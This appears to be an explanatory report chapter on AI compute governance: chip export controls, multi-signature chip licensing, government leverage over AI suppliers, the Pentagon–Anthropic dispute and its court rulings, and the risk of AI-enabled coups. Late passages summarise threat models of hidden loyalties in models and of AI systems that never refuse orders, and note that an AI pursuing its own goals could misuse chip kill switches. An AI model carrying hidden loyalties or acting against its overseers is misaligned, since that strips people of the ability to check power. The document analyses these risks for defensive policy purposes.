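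### Why chips are easier to control than code

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why computing power is the easiest of these to govern:

- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling.
- It is excludable, meaning that an owner can keep other people out. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, but two users can't use the same computing power at the same time. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.
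- It is countable. An inspector can count chips and look up how fast each type works.
- Very few companies can produce it.

The market shares in this table also come from Sastry and colleagues, and some are several years old.

| Step in the supply chain | Main company | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips for data centres | Nvidia, with over 90% of the market | United States |
| Manufacturing the most advanced chips for other firms | TSMC, with about 90% in 2020 | Taiwan |
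| Making the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, the only supplier | Netherlands |
| Making other production tools | Tokyo Electron, among others | Japan |

Each of these governments can refuse export licences to companies on its territory. The United States can also restrict exports from other countries, because its rules cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia.

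Control over chips still has gaps. A company could hide a data centre underground, and satellite images can't show what a data centre's chips are computing. Some specialised models also need little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

### Governments hold the leverage now

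The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it began considering licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sent to American customers. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to use Chinese chips, was also restricting imports.

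Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

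The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 this is roughly 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is about 750 chips. They would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule applies to rentals far too small for training a frontier model.

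To enforce the rule, the government needs cloud companies to know who their customers are. Chip sellers must now obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' identity and ownership, and must treat missing information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A broader proposal from January 2024 would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report those training large models, but the Biden administration left office without finalising it.

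A court may strike down the new rule. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

Congress may soon go further. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to put three bills into the annual defence package, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*:

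- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, and let Washington impose controls on foreign companies if negotiations failed.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking or checking advanced chips sent abroad.

Nvidia's industry association called chip tracking "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has since said it will make specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States use its location-tracking software.

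The public's formal role here is small. Anyone can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and voters elect the legislators who write the bills. These measures determine which foreign companies get chips, but they don't give Americans, or anyone else, a say in how American owners use their chips.

### How a shared licence would work

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe chips that need a digital licence, which could require signatures from several governments. With a wider group of key-holders, a large training run might work like this:

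1. The manufacturer seals each chip in a tamper-resistant case with a small security processor. The processor stores a list of key-holders and the number of signatures a licence needs.
2. The developer applies for a licence that names the chips, the size of the run and an expiry date.
3. Each key-holder who agrees signs the licence with a secret key. The chip can check a signature but can't forge one.
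4. If the licence has enough valid signatures, the chips run until it expires.
5. The developer applies for a renewal. Without one, the chips stop or go back to a short list of permitted uses.

The expiry date matters because the owner controls what information reaches the chips. An owner could block a message telling the chips to stop, but can't forge the signatures needed to renew the licence. If licences lasted 30 days, the 96-day run on 30,000 chips described earlier would need a first licence and three renewals, so the key-holders could end it at three points by refusing to renew.

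Sastry and colleagues compare this kind of control to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person. They suggest regulators, independent auditors or an international body as key-holders. A citizens' panel would be an addition to their list.

### Three signatures out of five

Suppose that the American government, a foreign government, the developer, an auditor and a citizens' panel each hold one key, and that any three signatures make a licence valid. Of the 31 groups these key-holders can form, the 16 with at least three members can permit a run. Blocking a run also takes three key-holders, because if only two refuse, the other three can still sign. The same 16 groups can therefore block a run.

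The arrangement is less balanced than it looks. The developer is asking for the licence, so it will always sign, and it needs only two of the other four to sign. The panel can therefore stop the run only if at least two of the remaining three, the two governments and the auditor, also refuse.

Other rules would give the panel more power:

| Rule | Groups that can permit a run | Groups that can block it | Allies the panel needs to block it |
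|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | 16 | 16 | Two |
| Any four of five | 6 | 26 | One |
| Any three, including the panel | 11 | 21 | None |

The panel also needs a safe way to use its key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret by encoding it in a curve. It takes two points to determine a straight line, three for a parabola, and a more complicated curve can take 16. If each of 30 panel members held one point, any 16 of them could sign together, but no fewer.

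As with government licences, a panel chosen by lot would be better at setting general conditions than at judging each application. It could set the conditions once a year and authorise a clerk to sign whenever the auditor confirmed that a run met them. But the panel would then depend on the auditor, much as Oakland's privacy commission depended on the police.

### What exists and what is only proposed

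Some of the technology needed to share control of the chips is already on sale. Nvidia and other companies sell processors with "confidential computing", which encrypts data while it is being processed and lets a chip prove which software it is running. Petrie and colleagues cite a prototype that uses this technology to test an AI model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer.

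A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted computer sends it a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

Petrie and colleagues call the complete system a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It is still a proposal. It would include a processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip, and would count the computing operations across thousands of chips without revealing what they were for. The researchers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect reaching a very high standard of security could take several years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same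 project, examines designs that trade security against speed of deployment.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends developing two simpler devices alongside them. One is a renewable licence on its own. The other, called a fixed set, restricts each chip to working with certain other chips, so that nobody can combine many small clusters into one large enough for frontier training.

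A cloud company could try a weaker version now by setting its chip-assignment software to block very large jobs that lack three signatures. This requirement would affect developers who rent their chips, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the cloud company could switch it off. A company that trains on its own chips, such as Google, would have to impose the requirement on itself.

### Could the owners get around it?

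An owner has the chips in its own building and can try to open them. If it did, the proposed case would erase the chip's secret keys, and could also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues want the case to withstand even a state's engineers, though they accept that early versions may not. They would add inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

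*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that chips already in use will keep running for years with few or no guarantees, although engineers may be able to add some features to them. The 30,000 H100s in the earlier example could complete their 96-day run whatever Nvidia put in its next chip. Proponents can answer that the most capable models keep needing more computing power, so older chips gradually fall behind. That helps control the frontier, but it won't prevent harm from a model that today's chips can already train.

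### Would it be safe to build?

A chip with a built-in mechanism for disabling it is an attractive target for hackers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied there were any and argued soon afterwards that building "kill switches" into chips would help hostile actors. Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers, or an AI system pursuing its own goals, might misuse such a mechanism to disable computers that people rely on.

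Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design, so that every country could inspect it, and would make it impossible to set off the tamper response remotely. But if an attack took the key-holders offline, the licences would expire and the chips would stop. They therefore suggest a permanent list of uses guaranteed to owners, so that small clusters and approved models could keep running without a licence. Engineers couldn't reliably correct a mistake in the list later, though.

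The permanent list also reduces the danger that a government will use a central off switch to silence critics or punish a company. Requiring several signatures helps too, although it creates new people to pressure. If the developer pays the auditor and the auditor always signs, the developer needs only one more signature under the any-three rule and two under the any-four rule. Publishing every signature would make a compliant auditor easier to spot.

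Sastry and colleagues themselves call multiparty control speculative and think it may be justified only in extreme scenarios. They point out that every party with a veto gains enormous power over technical progress, and that systems with many vetoes often block useful projects along with harmful ones. A panel that could stop any run on its own would have the leverage that company consultations lack, but it could also delay a model that designs medicines.

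### Why would a state share its keys?

The United States has little reason to let a panel of its own citizens, or a foreign government, stop American chips from running. Its recent rules strengthen its control. Petrie and colleagues expect states to consider sharing control only if they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

They use a simple model to argue that an agreement could then last. Their limits are roughly a 75% chance that a state that broke the agreement would win the race, a 10% chance of catastrophe from racing, and a victory worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, breaking it is worth

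0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

At these values, a state would gain almost nothing by defecting. But a state that thought victory was worth twice as much as the agreement would comply only if it put the chance of catastrophe at one in three or higher. Governments with different estimates of the danger would therefore disagree about whether to sign.

Even a signed agreement could fail. A state that makes its own chips could go back to producing them without the security processor. If one government could update the chips' software on its own, it could also remove the citizens' panel from the list of key holders, so an update would have to require at least as many signatures as a licence.

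## What can bind a government that controls or commands the compute?

Most of the hooks described so far need a state to enforce them. Regulators collect the fines and judges enforce the contracts. In the compliance condition, a company has little control over *p*, the chance of enforcement, but a government can lower it by dismissing an inspector, declining to prosecute or declaring an emergency.

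### How states command private compute

Governments can direct what happens in data centres they don't own, most simply through a contract. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. A supplier that signs can no longer set its own limits on how the department uses its AI.

Emergency powers go further. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a president can make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. President Biden used the Act in a 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025. It is less clear whether the Act could force a company to sell a model without its usual restrictions. The courts have sometimes stopped a president who acted without authorization from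 Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

A government can also designate a supplier as a security risk. Contractors then have to keep its products out of certain government work, so the supplier can lose far more than its own government contracts. Export licences give Washington a similar hold over chip companies' foreign sales.

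Some conditions concern what a model says. Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A vendor that breaks these terms may have to pay for its system's removal. The order responded to a real complaint, that one image generator had changed the race of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers, and it covers only what the government buys. But the government judges what counts as neutral, and a company that sells one model to everybody may change it for everybody to comply.

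Companies may also adjust their models to suit a government without being ordered to. Peter (2025) notes in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* that Meta said its model would accommodate American conservatism more than earlier versions, which some observers saw as an attempt to please the administration. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly follows its government's censorship rules. Peter compares this with the licensing of printing presses in early modern England, which gave one London guild a near-monopoly for almost two centuries.

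Ownership gives the most direct control. The US Department of Energy runs its own supercomputers for nuclear weapons research. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, though it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. A smaller stake can bring more influence, as when a Chinese state entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary in 2021 and got a seat on its board.

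### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms always barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the defence department at first raised no security concern about these terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

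That autumn the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law dated from before AI changed what surveillance could do. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

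Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. These threats were inconsistent, because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

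Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

This wider ban threatened Anthropic more than losing the agreement, which was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much.

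Hegseth signed formal designations on 3 March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
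| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, by 2 to 1 |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction | Designation in force; request for a rehearing pending |

#### The government's case

The government's supporters say elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how to fight a war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and said "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces.

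The appeals court's majority accepted much of this. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had suggested that a possible military operation would break its terms. If a model refused to cooperate during a battle, people could die. The majority held that the law didn't require a bad motive, only a reasonable judgement that the risk existed.

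Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, made the practical argument on CNBC in November. He asked who supplies the department "besides weapons developers", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which is broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

#### Anthropic's case

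In August Judge Rita Lin agreed with Anthropic that the government had punished it for disagreeing in public. She found that the government's only justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In the memo, the government warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the company can't reach a model once the department has installed it, and the government later dropped that claim. Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract the morning after the formal designation.

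Lin also gave a milder account of the incidents that the appeals court relied on. The agency whose researchers got refusals had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the department acted, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection to the operation.

The government's argument about reliability seems to me a good reason not to buy Claude, and nobody disputed its right to buy something else. The argument also gives some support to keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, but almost no support to Hegseth's original announcement, which would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll department.

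#### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). But in early December the court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations (Lotshaw, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, 2026).

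Anthropic has meanwhile survived, and it listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November in one of the largest offerings in history, while still claiming billions in lost business (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). A smaller company might not have lasted long enough to reach a judgment.

### Who was the check?

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but this did not stop the government from doing anything. On the day the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department with AI. A company's refusal limits the state only if every capable rival refuses too. The restrictions were also weaker than they sound, because they existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor block a forbidden use.

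The California court protected Anthropic from retaliation. It did not rule on whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance, because no party had asked it to. Under the order, the department can still end its contracts with Anthropic and use another company's model for both purposes, within whatever limits the law sets.

The public had no formal part in the dispute. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians sent the appeals court briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth said that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide, but his department asked only Anthropic. Amodei's critics also have a point, since nobody elected him to set the limits of military surveillance. A citizens' assembly could have examined those limits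 with a better claim to speak for the public than either man, though neither would have had to follow its conclusions.

### Six checks on a government

**Courts.** The split between the two courts shows the risk of relying on judges. The government had used two laws and, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it, "only had to win once". Courts are also cautious about intervening in national security matters. In April the appeals court weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, and sided with the department. Still, the California court stopped the broadest measures within a month.

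**Legislatures.** Congress had tried to prevent hasty designations by requiring certain steps first. Hegseth had to tell congressional committees why he was acting, but Lin found that his letters didn't describe any milder measures he had considered. The other law required the department to notify the company and give it a chance to respond. The department skipped that step, and the appeals court called the omission harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A procedure is a weak constraint if officials can skip it without losing the case, and courts could also excuse a failure to carry out a legal duty to consult the public.

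**Federal division of powers.** American states can regulate companies and their own police, but they have no authority over how the Pentagon uses AI. They can limit what federal agents can search by withholding data, as California does with number plate scans collected by its police. This safeguard failed in Mountain View for about three months in 2024, when one of the city's cameras was open to agencies across the country.

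**Elections.** The November 2026 elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress, so from January they can summon officials, demand documents and refuse to fund a programme. The executive did not change, and seventeen days after the vote Michael said that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Voters cannot replace the president until 2028, and by then the department may have built its systems around a more compliant supplier.

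**Independent agencies.** The closest AI case is that of Shira Perlmutter, head of the US Copyright Office. In May 2025 her office published a report that took a cautious view of whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work without permission. The administration tried to remove her shortly afterwards, and she sued. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place an order that keeps her in office during the case, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. She has kept her post so far, but a lower court has refused to block her dismissal and she is appealing (Moreno (2026), in *Copyright Chief Says Cook Ruling Bolsters Firing Challenge*). The administration has also bypassed her by telling the court in the OpenAI case that training is fair use.

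**A free press.** Reporters described both sides' positions in January and February, so the ultimatum became public. The department then used the publicity against Anthropic. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater risk. Lin ruled that the government had punished protected speech, but the appeals court's majority thought the designation followed from the contract dispute alone. If that view stands, a company in the same position might hesitate to talk to journalists.

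None of these checks depends on a public deliberation. The White House Accord does not add another check, because the companies promised to control themselves and the government promised nothing comparable.

### Could AI make rulers independent of soldiers and officials?

Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and this informal check backs up the formal ones. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were slow or reluctant to act, and enough members got into the building to vote down martial law, 190 to 0. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

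Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. They describe three dangers:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally and never refuse an order.
- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system that other people go on to use. A company executive could do this as well as a head of state.
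- A small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than people at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If copies of one AI model command the 20 units instead, they will probably all make the same choice, and a 10% chance of refusal then leaves a 90% chance that all 20 obey. This uniformity could also help defenders, because a model that reliably refused to take part in a coup would refuse in every unit.

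Many of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose rely on that. They recommend that developers and governments agree on rules that forbid AI systems from assisting a coup, build those rules into the systems, and let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties. Companies, they say, should protect their models against tampering and publish information about what the models can do. They also recommend that governments buy from several suppliers, spread access to advanced AI across different branches of the state, and avoid giving any one person control over military AI.

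The Anthropic dispute shows how hard this would be. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, that would matter a great deal to someone planning a coup. The appeals court has now let the Defense Department treat such limits as a supply chain risk. Seventeen former security officials, including a former director of national intelligence, told the court that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The "all lawful uses" standard would formally forbid using AI in a coup, but the executive's own lawyers would usually be the first to judge what is lawful.

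Armies still rely on people to fly, repair and guard most of what they use, and that may not change for many years. Removing people's ability to refuse orders may also matter less than the paper implies. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mostly join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters who can control broadcasting and create an impression of success may therefore not need loyal machines. With such machines, they would still need people to accept their rule afterwards.

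Many of the safeguards also depend on the people they are meant to restrain. A president who wanted personally loyal AI would also appoint the officials who write the purchasing rules. Sharing advanced AI more widely would reduce the danger of a coup, but it would give more people the means to cause other kinds of harm. There is no record of AI-enabled coups from which to estimate the risk. These points weaken the forecast more than the case for precautions. Using several suppliers and outside audits is sensible even if a coup is very unlikely, and it is easier to arrange before the military depends on one system.

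### Deliberation that the government didn't ask for

In Taiwan, voters could remove the ministers who invited the public to deliberate. China's government also consults the public. It published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and asked for comments. The final version, issued that July, was milder. For example, the draft made developers responsible for the accuracy of their training data, while the final version required them to take effective measures to improve it. The government also wanted a strong AI industry, so the comments may only have confirmed what some officials already thought.

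In 2005 the Chinese township of Zeguo brought together about 275 randomly selected residents to rank 30 possible building projects, with help from James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll. The local congress adopted the residents' priorities, which gave them more influence than participants have had in some company consultations. But the residents could not choose to discuss censorship or vote out the national leaders who decide how China uses its AI. The political scientists Baogang He and Mark Warren call this combination "authoritarian deliberation". A government may use it to learn what people want and avoid unrest while keeping all its power.

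Democratic governments can also ignore a process they didn't choose. In 2010 about 950 Icelanders, mostly chosen at random, discussed what a new constitution should contain. A council of 25 citizens wrote a draft, and in 2012 about two-thirds of voters supported using it as the basis for a new constitution. Parliament did not pass the draft before the 2013 election, and the next government dropped it. The vote was only advisory, and the new ministers had not promised to follow it.

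Citizens can also organise an assembly themselves. In November 2011, when Belgium had gone more than 500 days without a full government, volunteers brought 704 people to Brussels for a day of discussion called the G1000. Politicians had no duty to act on the results and mostly didn't. The assembly's main effect came years later, when people from the G1000 organisation helped design East Belgium's permanent council, which has a legal right to an answer from parliament.

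So deliberation can constrain an unwilling government if an earlier government gave it a legal role that the current one can't easily remove. Ireland's constitution works this way, because ministers can't amend it without a referendum. The US has no national referendums, so a rule on military AI would have to come from Congress. A citizens' assembly could help write one, for example on whether agencies may use AI to analyse Americans' data in bulk. To avoid what happened to the notice requirement, the law would have to void any decision for which officials skipped a step, and let outside groups sue. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass it.
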